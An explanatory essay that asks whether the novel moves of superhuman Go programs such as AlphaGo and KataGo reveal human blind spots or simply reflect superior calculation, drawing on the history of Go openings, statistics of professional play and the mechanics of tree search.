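# What superhuman Go programs show about human blind spots, machine search and the limits of intelligence

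## The claim, and the Go and computing needed to judge it

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China over 2,500 years ago. In 2016 and 2017 computer programs overtook the best human players, and they played some moves that professionals had neglected or rejected for centuries. Many commentators conclude from this that machines search a wider space of possibilities than human experts do, and so find good options that whole professions have missed. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a world champion. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, the company's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), credited AlphaGo with "entirely new strategies" and with finding its way through a "massive search space". Jeff Watkins, a technology consultant quoted in ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, spoke of "original strategies that humans had not anticipated".

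The lesson matters well beyond Go. Professionals had studied a game with fixed rules for centuries, and almost every match had a clear winner. If they still overlooked good moves, experts in fields with slower and less clear feedback may be overlooking much more, and a machine could far surpass them. But perhaps the professionals overlooked nothing. A move can be excellent for a program that correctly works out the next thirty replies and poor for a person who cannot, in which case people were right to avoid it. Which of these happened is an empirical question, and the reader needs to know a little about Go and computing to see what evidence would answer it.

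### The game, and why it resisted programming

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, with Black going first. Stones never move once placed. A player captures an opposing stone, or a connected string of stones, by occupying every empty point next to it, and removes it from the board. The aim is to surround more territory than the opponent. Under the rules in the British Go Association's *How to Play*, each surrounded empty point and each captured stone scores one. The game ends when both players pass. Moving first is worth about seven points, so White receives compensation points, called komi, which tournaments often set at 7.5 to avoid draws. A weaker player can also start with up to nine extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. The number needed to make a game even measures the gap between two players, and Go grades use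 the same unit.

These rules allow an enormous number of games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates that Go has about 250 legal moves a turn and lasts about 150 moves, against 35 and 80 for chess. Raising the number of moves per turn to the power of the game's length gives roughly 10^360 lines of play in Go and 10^123 in chess. There are fewer positions, because many lines lead to the same one. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) defines a position as legal if every string of stones has at least one empty point beside it. The full board has about 2.1 × 10^170 legal positions, which is about 1.2 per cent of all the ways to make each of the 361 points empty, black or white. *The Number of Legal Go Positions* (Tromp) prints the exact count.

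No computer can work through all that, but none can search chess to the end either, so the numbers alone do not explain why Go programs stayed so weak. Chess programs look some moves ahead and score the resulting position, and counting the material on the board gives a fair score. Go has no comparably simple score, because a stone from the opening can decide a fight hundreds of moves later, and a lead in territory often means a worse position elsewhere. The best scoring rules of the time judged positions at a beginner's level, according to Gelly and colleagues (2012) in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*. Kierulf (2015), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, thought the lack of a simple scoring rule was a bigger obstacle than the number of legal moves.

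From 2006, programmers got round this by having their programs play the game out many times with partly random moves and count how often each side won. The programs reached strong amateur level but were still much weaker than professionals. In 2010 a program given seven handicap stones beat the professional Catalin Taranu, and in 2012 another given five beat Takemiya Masaki, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

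### How the programs passed the professionals

AlphaGo judged moves and positions much better than earlier programs because it used neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. Training adjusts a network's settings until its outputs fit the examples. The policy is the part of the network that gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. The value is the network's estimate of who will win from a position. Tree search looks ahead by building a tree of possible moves and replies, using the policy to choose branches and the value to judge the positions they lead to. Self-play is training in which a program learns from games against itself.

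In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by 5 games to 0. Experts had predicted that a program would need at least ten more years to beat one of the world's elite players, according to Silver and Hassabis (2016) in *AlphaGo*. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Commentators called its style refreshing and a few of its moves highly surprising, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). In January 2017 a stronger version won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. In May of that year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, takes 2017 as the date when programs reached the top of the human range.

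Later in 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). They gave it the rules but no human games. It started from random moves, learned by self-play for three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The standard program now is KataGo, an open-source program that the American computer scientist David Wu developed from the same line of methods. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* describes it as a standard training tool. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but he had two handicap stones.

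### What "wider" can mean

A machine might search more widely than a person by examining more positions before each move, learning from more games, or trying a greater range of strategies. People who make the claim seldom say which they mean, and a program can do more than a person in one of these ways and less in another.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo can weigh 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, far more than any human can. Yet in its match with Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's Deep Blue had in its chess match with Garry Kasparov. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo made up the difference by choosing positions more intelligently and judging them more precisely. Hassabis also writes that the program considered only the most promising paths.

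The comparison is more lopsided when measured in games. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake and colleagues, 2016) estimates that AlphaGo had in effect learned from 100 million games or more by the time it met Lee Sedol, who had probably played around 50,000 in his life. That ratio of 2,000 to one compares AlphaGo with a single player. To explain what a whole profession missed, the better comparison is with all the games professionals learn from, including each other's and those of past players. The AlphaGo Zero paper puts this inheritance at millions of games over thousands of years, which reduces AlphaGo's advantage to a factor of perhaps ten or a hundred. AlphaGo Zero had played only 4.9 million games against itself when it won its match 100–0, which may be no more than the human tradition contains, so a surplus of games cannot be the whole explanation.

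The range of strategies matters most for the claim, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. For the original AlphaGo, DeepMind trained a policy to predict human experts' moves, then improved a copy by self-play until the copy won more than 80 per cent of games against the first version. Yet the human-imitating policy guided the tree search better than the stronger one. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans pick "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas training to win concentrates on the single best move. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, millions of extra games made the policy stronger while narrowing the range of moves it favoured.

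AlphaGo Zero shows that self-play can cover the game unevenly. During training it discovered several of the joseki that professionals use (standard sequences of moves, usually in a corner, that players regard as fair to both sides), and it eventually favored variations that nobody had known. But it was late to learn ladders, which are simple chases that can run right across the board and that human beginners encounter almost at once.

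### Two readings of an unfamiliar move

Nobody disputes that the programs play differently from people. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did but lost to AlphaGo Zero, so they inferred that self-play may lead to a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". But we would expect this difference under either of two quite different explanations of the new moves.

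On the blind-spot reading, experts could have recognised with their own abilities that the new moves were good, but shared habit kept them from considering the moves or led them to wrongly reject them. On the calculation reading, the moves are good only for a player who can calculate what follows. Suppose a new move gains three points over the customary one if the player handles the follow-up correctly, and loses five otherwise. A program that gets the follow-up right nine times in ten gains 2.2 points on average. A professional who gets it right half the time loses one point on average, and should keep playing the customary move.

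The idea that a move's worth depends on who plays on is already there in the definition of value that Silver and colleagues use. Let p be a way of playing that both sides follow from a position s, and let z be the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The value of the position is then the average result:

v^p(s) = E[z | s, both sides follow p]

Perfect play never worsens the result a player can get against the best possible opponent. Its value function is v*, which nobody can compute for the full board. AlphaGo's value network instead approximates v^p, the value function for the program's own strong policy. So when a program rates a new move a above the customary move b, it is predicting the results of games between players like itself.

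Let m be the program's way of playing and h that of human experts. Let v^m(a) and v^h(a) be the value of the position after move a, to the player who makes it, when play continues in each of these ways. On both readings, v^m(a) > v^m(b), where b is the old move. The calculation reading adds that v^h(a) ≤ v^h(b), meaning that the old move was at least as good among humans. The blind-spot reading requires both that v^h(a) > v^h(b) and that experts had the means to find this out.

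The calculation reading would not make the professionals timid or foolish either. Gelly and colleagues observe that the difference between an easy win and a hard one doesn't matter against a perfect opponent. Real opponents make mistakes, so it helps to steer towards positions that offer many ways of winning. A player who sometimes misreads may be showing good judgement by preferring simple, sturdy positions.

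### Telling the readings apart

One test is whether old game records show that humans had already tried the move and rejected it. If professionals played it in many serious games, lost with it and gave it up, an explanation based on the limits of human calculation becomes more likely, because players of their ability had given the move a fair trial. If teachers condemned it on principle and hardly anyone tried it, habit is the better explanation. Complete absence from the records doesn't show that nobody considered the move, since a professional can read out the replies and discard it without playing it.

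Another test is whether experts can use the move once someone shows it to them. If they take it up, explain it in terms they already had and win with it, then it was within their reach in at least one sense. But they may have memorised it without understanding it. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that in the second game of the 2026 match, Shin followed one of the long joseki of the AI era for more than 50 moves without an error. That is strong evidence that a professional can learn what the machines play, but weaker evidence that professionals could have worked it out themselves or could cope with an opponent who departs from the known sequence.

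Hindsight also makes a discovery look easier than it was. If a move raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent, it takes about 2,500 games to tell the improvement from luck with reasonable confidence (two standard errors). Few professionals could play that many games to test a single opening move, but a program that plays millions of games can. Such a move would help humans as soon as they heard of it, but it would be an exaggeration to call their failure to find it a blind spot.

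The most direct test is whether the move still gains when humans play the continuation. Ideally, evenly matched professionals would play many games from two positions that differ only in the move at issue, which would measure v^h(a) and v^h(b). The result is hard to predict because a difficult position is difficult for both players, though the one who chose the complications may suffer less from them. The professionals would also have to keep playing games until the move no longer surprised them. In the opening game of the 2026 match, which Shin lost, KataGo made an early approach in a corner from an unusual distance. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin judged it "about a one-point mistake" but also said that it made a month of preparation useless. If Shin's judgement was right, the move was slightly bad and worked because it was strange, not because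 it was deep or a good option that humans had overlooked.

### What the answer implies about limits

On the blind-spot reading, Go is one of the last places to expect overlooked options, because its rules never change and bad ideas visibly lose games. That Go professionals still had blind spots suggests that experts in fields with weaker feedback have more of them. There would then be room to improve on expert performance in many fields. Some of those improvements would take little computation, since a machine would not need to out-calculate anyone to find them, and human experts could adopt some of them once they saw them.

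On the calculation reading, Go is an unusually favourable case for machines. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules and used them to compute exactly which position each sequence of moves would produce. Nobody can simulate a patient or an economy that exactly. Go would therefore overstate how far machines can surpass experts in fields where consequences are hard to compute. In fields where a computer can follow or check each step exactly, such as formal mathematics, machines might surpass experts by as much as they do in Go, and unaided humans would be unable to close most of the gap.

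Some of the new moves may fit one reading and some the other. The argument about limits then depends on how much of the machines' lead each kind of move explains, and handicap stones give a rough unit for measuring this. After Shin's win, the professional Park Jung-sang said in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult without ten years of learning. If Park is right, study alongside the programs has been worth about a stone or more to the best human player, who still needs a handicap of roughly two stones.

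## The historical record: how human Go strategy developed before 2016

Professionals changed their minds about the opening several times before any program was strong enough to advise them. Their game records show which moves they tried and when they gave them up, and their writings sometimes explain why. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) follows these changes through 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, of which 86,789 predate 2016. The games come from Games of Go on Disk, a database that Go historians have maintained since 2001.

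Players name a point near a corner by counting lines in from the two nearest edges. The 4-4 point is on the fourth line from both edges, and the 3-4 point is on the third line from one and the fourth from the other. Games usually start in the corners, where the edges already close off two sides of a territory.

### Fixed stones and the four houses

The earliest games in the database come from seventeenth-century China, where custom required the first four stones to be placed on the 4-4 points, one in each corner. Japanese players had already dropped this rule. Rapley (2025), in *Shinfuseki*, a history of Japanese openings, explains that dropping it allowed a greater range of opening play, particularly from lopsided points such as 3-4. Players could try these openings without first discovering that the old start was bad. The rule lasted far longer in China, and a post in Sensei's Library's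 *Forum for 4-4 Point* (2010) dates its formal abolition to 1949. The rule, rather than an oversight, kept Chinese players from opening on the 3-4 point.

In Japan the Tokugawa shogunate paid stipends to four families of professionals, known as houses, whose heads and heirs played exhibition games every year in Edo castle. Go Magic's *Dosaku* associates the Honinbo house, and its seventeenth-century master Dosaku, with whole-board strategy, in which a player judges a move by how it works with distant stones as well as by its local result. It describes the rival Yasui house as specialists in local fighting. Only a handful of games survive from each year of the period, too few to show which results persuaded other players. But players had an obvious reason to imitate the Honinbo house, because seven of its heads held the highest office in the game, against three from the other houses, by Rapley's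 count.

By the nineteenth century Black usually began on a 3-4 point. In the opening named after Honinbo Shusaku, Black took 3-4 points in three corners and then made a small, solid diagonal move. White did not yet receive komi, the points that compensate for moving second, so Black started ahead and could play safely. Similar openings lasted for generations but have since almost disappeared, largely because komi was introduced. Moves that players abandoned after that change may have been good under the old scoring.

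### The new openings of 1933

In the autumn of 1933 two young professionals, Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen, began to play openings that broke with the house tradition. By convention, players made their first move in a corner at 3-4, 5-4 or 5-3. All three points are nearer one side than the other, and players usually followed them with slow local development. Kitani and Go Seigen preferred the symmetrical 4-4 and 3-3 points, which settle a corner in one move and free the player to develop elsewhere. Go Seigen also played tengen, the centre point of the board. The style became known as shin fuseki, or "new opening".

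The argument that followed anticipated the two interpretations of the programs' moves. Honinbo Shusai, the head of the last great house and the leading opponent of the new style, wrote that the old style worked by "shrinking the board and making it easy to read". In Go, reading means calculating the replies to a move, so Shusai was defending convention as a way to keep the game within human abilities. Kubomatsu Katsukiyo, who had taught Kitani, similarly thought in 1930 that professionals avoided tengen more because it led to endless variations than because it had a clear flaw. Yasunaga Hajime, who wrote most of the book that popularised shin fuseki, instead blamed habit, arguing that excessive faith in precedent had held the game back.

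The results drew attention but did not settle the argument. Go Seigen won the autumn league undefeated, and Kitani won six games and lost one. When the magazine *Kido* surveyed leading professionals in March 1934, almost all said it was too early to judge, and they were right to be cautious after so few games. Many credited the pair's talent rather than their openings.

Go Seigen also tried the new style against Shusai, in a game that ran from October 1933 to January 1934. His first three stones went on the 3-3 point, a 4-4 point and tengen. Shusai won by two points, although Go Seigen had the advantage of playing first without giving komi. This game was a poor test of the opening too, because, as Rapley describes, Shusai could adjourn whenever he liked and study the position for days.

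The database shows that the break was less sudden than it looked. White had already opened a corner on the 4-4 point in roughly a quarter of the early games in the spring 1933 league. Honinbo Shuei had regularly played that move a generation before, probably because it let White catch up quickly. Players had occasionally used tengen since the 1670s. Only the 3-3 point was essentially new as a first move in a corner.

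Players soon dropped the wilder experiments, such as opening on the 5-5 point, and tengen became rare again. The 4-4 and 3-3 points stayed in use, alongside the old moves that Kitani and Go Seigen had condemned on principle. By 1938 Kitani was playing the 3-4 point again, in Shusai's last professional game. Professionals had overlooked some good openings, but Kitani and Go Seigen had also been wrong to reject the conventional ones.

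### Komi and the Chinese opening

According to the Go historian John Fairbairn in *When did 6.5 komi start?* (2011), an online discussion, professionals had always known that Black had an advantage, but many disliked komi because they thought a match should consist of several games, with the players changing colours. Experiments with komi became more common in the 1920s and 1930s, and in 1949 the first written professional rules set it at 4.5 points. Players had long thought 5 about right, and the rule-makers rounded down partly out of respect for the objectors. One Japanese tournament moved to 5.5 in 1955, but two of the most prestigious did not switch until 1975.

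Japan's main professional body, the Nihon Ki-in, voted for a komi of 6.5 in September 2002. Its report, *History of Topics 2002*, says the main reason was a survey of about 15,000 games from 1996 to 2001, of which Black had won 51.86 per cent. Fairbairn puts more weight on the fear of falling behind other countries, since Korea was already changing to 6.5 and China had gone to 7.5. The survey evidence was still strong, because the standard error was about 0.4 percentage points and Black's win rate was more than four standard errors above 50 per cent. Over the next 19,702 Japanese games Black won 50.59 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from an even split.

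Komi should be the easiest convention in Go to test, because every even game provides evidence about it. Yet Japanese professionals took almost half a century to raise it from 5.5 to 6.5 points. A small error in a corner sequence would be much harder to detect from results, because the sequence appears in only some games.

The right komi also depends on who is playing and how long they have to think. According to the online discussion *The size of komi*, Black wins more than 56 per cent of very fast professional games. Higher komi also changed the openings. Black could no longer play as defensively, and White no longer had to take such risks to catch up.

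The Chinese opening was one of the more ambitious ways for Black to begin. Black takes a 4-4 point in one corner and a 3-4 point in an adjacent corner, then plays on the side between them. Players had usually secured the 3-4 corner with a second stone close by. Here Black leaves that corner looser so that the third stone can support both corners. If White enters the area, Black can gain territory while attacking.

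The idea took a long time to catch on. According to Matthews in *Fuseki On Your Side*, Kitani tried the side formation in a top title match in 1959, and a leading Japanese amateur used a version of the full opening in 1961. The Chinese player Chen Zude took it up while preparing for a match against a strong Japanese professional, and played it in 1965. It reappeared in a Japanese tournament in 1968, when observers called it a souvenir from China, but became fashionable only in 1973. No single victory seems to have persuaded professionals to adopt it. Chen's reputation may have helped. The European Go Federation's *Obituary of Chen Zude* says he was the first modern Chinese player to beat a Japanese nine dan, the top professional rank, in an even game.

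Japanese professionals found a new opening in China, which was surprising because Japanese players were by then far stronger than the Chinese (Zhao, 2023, *Two Faces of Socialist Weiqi, 1956-1966*). The two countries exchanged teams regularly in the 1960s, and Chinese players, with their own habits, had developed an opening that the Japanese had tried but not pursued.

### Why conventions lasted, and what competition could correct

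Students of Go learned from teachers, the games of strong players and books of joseki. A joseki saves a lot of work because earlier players have already examined the replies and judged the result fair. But students learn that judgment along with the moves and may never check it. Lin (2017), in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, recalls that everyone who had learned the old joseki for a 3-3 invasion played its last two exchanges automatically, even though those exchanges needlessly strengthened the opponent.

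A famous player's opinion could also lead professionals to abandon a move. In 1996 Go Seigen criticised a particular eighth move that had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate. Beheim reports that it disappeared from professional play soon afterwards. Go Seigen may have been right, but once people stopped playing the move, there were no new results to show whether he was wrong.

Bad luck can also lead professionals to drop a good new move. A move that would win 52 per cent of games against equal opponents still has about one chance in nine of losing the first three. Matthews writes that professionals eventually try "all the reputable possibilities" in a position, but a move may need some trials before it becomes reputable.

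However, professionals had strong reasons to find mistakes. In Japan, the houses competed for prestige and office. Later, players won promotion through league results and earned money from newspaper-sponsored tournaments. Zhao describes Chinese professionals who lived on support from wealthy patrons or on the stakes of their games. A player who found a refutation of a popular opening could profit immediately. Rapley suggests that this may be why young players could overturn tradition in Go, while the heads of tea-ceremony schools still control their tradition.

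Competition is less effective at removing an error that everyone shares. If two players each lose half a point by following the same habit, neither gains on the other, and the result gives them no reason to change. The habit puts a player at a disadvantage only when somebody else finds the better move, and even then half a point decides few games. We should therefore expect professionals to have abandoned moves that lose quickly to a known reply, but kept some that were slightly inferior. The quality of their decisions, as later evaluated with a program, stayed nearly flat from 1950 to 2016, so changing fashions did not necessarily mean better play.

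### What professionals learned from one another

Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath (2014), in *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior*, tested how much professionals follow their own experience and how much everyone else's. They took 31,137 games from 1956 to 2009, in which 207 players played Black, and recorded whether Black's first move was on the 4-4 point. Nearly all the other first moves were on the 3-4 point.

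For each game they computed how often the player had opened on the 4-4 point in the previous two years, x, and how often professionals in general had done so, y. They also included the move's recent success for that player, q, and for the population, r. Leaving out the terms that let these effects modify one another, their model of the probability p of a 4-4 opening is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + βx + γy + κq + ηr + controls

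Here β measures how strongly a player's own habit influences the choice of move, and γ measures the influence of the move's general popularity. Both can differ from player to player. The controls include the komi and the opponent's record with the move. Because the model includes both x and y, we can test whether the population's behaviour still predicts the next move once we know the player's own habits.

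The popularity of an opening move among professionals predicted a player's choice about as well as the player's own habits did. An average player opened on the 4-4 point 53.2 per cent of the time. If that player had used it in 60 per cent of recent games, the predicted figure rose to 58.7 per cent. If professionals in general had used it in 60 per cent of games, the figure rose to 59.0 per cent, or to 61.4 per cent if the move had also been winning ten percentage points more often than the 3-4 point. Players aged 14 to 18 followed other professionals most and their own experience least. Lee Sedol, who later lost to AlphaGo, was among those who followed general trends most closely.

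Takemiya Masaki, at the other extreme, opened on the 4-4 point in all but 6 of his 520 games as Black in the database. The move's revival began with him in 1968. Over the next five years he won 64 per cent of his games, against an average of 61.5 per cent for Black. Even if all 520 games fell in those years, the standard error would be about two percentage points, so his results alone could not show that the opening was better. Other players who took it up must have judged the positions for themselves, followed a fashion, or done both.

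White's replies then changed too. In the late 1960s White answered the 4-4 opening with the same 3-4 point in an adjacent corner nearly 80 per cent of the time. By 1977 that reply had fallen to about 30 per cent, and two of the newer replies had been winning more often. The 4-4 opening peaked that year at 78 per cent of games, declined as its results worsened, and peaked again at 82 per cent in 1996. Beheim and colleagues describe these changes as an arms race.

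The statistics can't prove that players copied one another, because their choices would also change together if several professionals independently worked out the same strong reply. Beheim and colleagues also warn that players may imitate successful people rather than successful moves, which could spread useless or even harmful habits. But the pattern fits a population that explores very unevenly. When someone succeeds with an unusual move, many others study it and the replies to it, while unfashionable alternatives get little attention.

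More players did not always bring more variety. Beheim measured the variety of the first two moves by an effective number of openings:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening i. If ten openings were equally common, D would be 10, and it falls as a few come to dominate. Variety soared in the 1930s, and one period with only 197 players reached 25.7. It fell sharply after the war, recovered in the 1970s and early 1980s, and then dropped to low points in 1996 and 2012, even though the number of players had grown enormously. Over the same decades many small communities of players merged into a few large ones. Beheim suggests that highly connected players settle on a consensus too quickly, which would also explain how a separate Chinese community could contribute something new.

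### How much of the game people had tried

There are 16,902 possible ways to play the first two moves, counting rotations and reflections of the board as the same. Only 256 of them appear in Beheim's 118,348 games, and eight account for 90 per cent of the games. Professionals didn't need to test most of the missing openings in tournaments, because they are plainly poor, such as those in which Black begins on the edge of the board.

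The first seven moves of a game allow 9.4 × 10^16 possibilities. If each of the 86,789 recorded games from before 2016 had begun differently, together they would have covered less than one in a trillion. Even if only two moves were worth considering at each turn, there would be about 10^15 ways to play the first 50 moves, and the recorded games could have covered at most one in 13 billion. People could learn principles that applied to many positions, but they could test only a tiny fraction of the sequences.

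The record is especially thin for the centuries in which professionals supposedly rejected the programs' moves. Only 8,816 of the games date from 1945 or earlier, and those from the last few decades of that period are almost all Japanese. Nearly two thirds of the pre-2016 games date from 1992 or later. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, about 56 times as many as the whole pre-2016 collection contains.

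The database is missing many professional games, even from recent years. The Japanese figures that Fairbairn cites imply about 3,800 games a year between 2002 and 2007. At that rate, Japan alone would have produced some 90,000 games from 1992 to 2015, but the database has only 56,509 for the whole world. Even if the true total were ten times the size of the collection, it would make little difference to the share of possible sequences that people had tried. But the missing games could matter a lot to a claim that no professional had ever played a particular move.

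We can therefore date the rise and fall of common openings with some confidence, but a rare opening may have been played before the earliest game anyone has found. Analysis done outside tournaments is even harder to trace. Kubomatsu published a study of tengen in 1930, years before he began to play it regularly. Kitani and Go Seigen worked out many of their ideas at an inn during the summer of 1933, and tournament records don't include the ideas they examined there and discarded.

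Game records don't show who thought of a move, so the origin of even a famous one can be uncertain. Shusai's 160th move against Go Seigen came after a week's adjournment. It broke into Black's territory and helped decide the game. Go Seigen's teacher later said that one of Shusai's pupils had found it. According to Rapley, another pupil agreed but said that Shusai had not been in the room and might have seen the move independently.

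## How the programs search, and how much

Like a human professional, a Go program can try only a tiny fraction of the possible moves and replies. How it chooses which to examine affects which good moves it is likely to miss.

### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

The program builds a tree from the current position, in which each branch is a legal move leading to the position after it. It keeps three numbers for every branch. P is the prior, the probability that the policy gave the move before any search. N is the number of visits, or times the search has passed through the move. Q is the average value of the positions those visits reached, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win for the player making the move. During training, Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero make 1,600 passes before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

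A pass begins with selection. The program goes down the tree from the current position, and at each position s it follows the move a with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s, a) is the number of visits to move a from s, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s. Selection ends when the program reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.

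The program then adds the legal moves from that position to the tree, each with no visits and a Q of 0. It runs the neural network once to get a prior for each new move and a value for the position. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played quick games to the end from such positions and recorded who won, but AlphaGo Zero uses only the network's estimate.

In the last step, called backup, the program goes back along the path it took, adds one visit to each move's count, and includes the new value in each move's average. It reverses the value's sign at alternate moves because a position that is good for Black is bad for White.

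When the passes are finished, a program playing to win chooses the move with the most visits. This is safer than choosing the move with the highest average, because an average over three visits may be high by luck. The most-visited move has kept a good average while the search examined many replies to it. The program keeps the part of the tree below the move it plays and continues from there on its next turn.

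In the formula, Q favours moves that have worked well so far. The other term is a bonus for moves that the program has examined little in proportion to their priors. The bonus shrinks as a move collects visits and grows slowly while the program is visiting other moves. The constant c determines how much the bonus counts against the results. Suppose that c is 1 and that a position has three moves, with 16 visits between them:

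| Move | Prior | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4 / 11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The next pass goes through B. If it reaches a position worth −0.4 to this player, B's average drops from 0.20 to 0.10 and its score drops to about 0.28, so the pass after that goes through A.

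### How long an unlikely move has to wait

The formula also determines when the program will first look at a move with a very low prior. Suppose all the moves look equally good, so only their bonuses differ. The size of c then makes no difference, because it multiplies every bonus equally, so we can set it to 1. An untried move with prior P has a bonus of P√N(s), and a move b that already has visits has a bonus of P(b)√N(s) / (1 + N(b)). The program tries the untried move once 1 + N(b) has reached P(b)/P for every other move b. Since the priors add up to 1, this takes about 1/P visits in total.

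A move with a prior of one in ten thousand therefore gets its first visit only after the position has had nearly 10,000 visits. A search of 1,600 visits does not reach it. (One in ten thousand is the chance usually quoted of a human playing Move 37, AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol.) The program also needs about 10,000 visits to find a plan that takes two moves, each with a prior of one in a hundred, if the opponent's reply in between is obvious.

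The program takes much longer to try a move if it has already found a good alternative. Suppose that the moves it has tried average 0.1, or a 55 per cent chance of winning. The untried move starts at 0, so its bonus has to reach 0.1. With c at 1, √N(s) must reach about 1,000, which takes a million visits. The bonus has no upper limit, so the program would examine every legal move if it could search for ever, but in a real game it may never try some of them.

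Training could make the neglect permanent. After each game, Silver and colleagues adjusted the network so that its priors moved towards the share of visits each move had received, and its values towards the actual result. A move that gets no visits would have an even lower prior next time. To counter this, they added random noise to the priors of the moves available in the current position during self-play:

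P = 0.75p + 0.25η

Here p is the network's prior for a move, and η is the move's share of random noise, with the shares of all legal moves adding up to 1. The shares are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which gives most of the noise to a few moves and almost none to the rest. Near the start of a game, if the moves still look equal, the noise raises a one-in-ten-thousand prior enough for the search to visit that move within 1,600 passes in roughly one position out of eleven. Over millions of games, the search therefore tries unlikely moves many times.

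However, the noise affects only the move that the program is about to play, not the moves further down the tree. The program also seldom plays a move that it has visited only once. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, it picks each move with a probability equal to that move's share of the visits, so a move with one visit has one chance in 1,600. After that, it plays the most visited move. A new move gets more visits only if it leads to a position that the network values highly. If the network undervalues that position, the program will drop the move, much as professionals could drop a good opening after a few unlucky losses.

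### How many positions programs examine

Chess offers the clearest comparison, because programs with two very different kinds of search have played each other. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that applies the AlphaGo Zero method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, a champion program similar in design to Deep Blue. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which skips a branch when the player provably has a better option, and many rules of thumb for skipping other branches.

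| Program | Reported amount of search | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 70 million a second | 70 million |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 80,000 a second | 80,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 1,600 in 0.4 seconds | 4,000 |
| KataGo (Go, 2026) | 26,000 in 20 seconds | 1,300 |

With a minute for each move, AlphaZero could examine about 4.8 million positions and Stockfish about 4.2 billion. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a longer match, in which the program won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. The paper puts the search speeds at 60,000 positions a second for AlphaZero and about 60 million for Stockfish, so the ratio was still about a thousand to one.

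Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero examined fewer positions but more than made up for this by choosing and judging them better. Silver and colleagues also suggest that AlphaZero benefited from averaging the values of the positions below a move, because the network's errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta search instead works back from the best play it can find for each side, so a single large error can determine the result.

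The table's figure for KataGo comes from Korea JoongAng Daily, on the assumption that each of the newspaper's "variations" is one visit. Speed also depends on the hardware and the size of the network, so KataGo's lower speed doesn't mean it is weaker than AlphaGo Zero.

Even 26,000 visits would be very few if the program spread them evenly. An empty Go board allows 361 first moves and 360 replies to each, or 129,960 pairs, so KataGo could not try each pair once in 20 seconds. It can read deeply only because the priors rule out nearly all moves.

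### How many positions people examine

Most of the research on human search is about chess. Between 1938 and 1943, de Groot showed players, including grandmasters and two world champions, unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move (*Thought and Choice in Chess*, 1978). He expected the masters to choose better moves and calculate deeper, but they only chose better moves. The averages usually quoted from these experiments are about 35 positions per decision for both top and average players, and grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations.

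De Groot found a much larger difference in what players could take in at a glance. He showed four players a series of positions for two to fifteen seconds each and scored how well they reconstructed them. The former world champion Max Euwe and de Groot himself, a master, each earned 93 per cent of the points. A former city champion earned 68 per cent and a weaker player 51 per cent. One player at each level is a very small sample, but the gap between master and non-master was wide. The masters saw groups of cooperating pieces and the threats between them, which guided their attention to a few promising moves. A Go program's policy and value similarly guide its search towards promising moves.

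Later experiments found that strong players search more than de Groot's figures suggest. In 2004 Campitelli and Gobet gave players more complex positions and found that stronger players searched faster, deeper and more. Their strong masters sometimes examined ten times as many positions as players in earlier studies. In *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players, including six grandmasters. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, and both groups searched much faster than the players in older studies. Connors and colleagues still thought their findings supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

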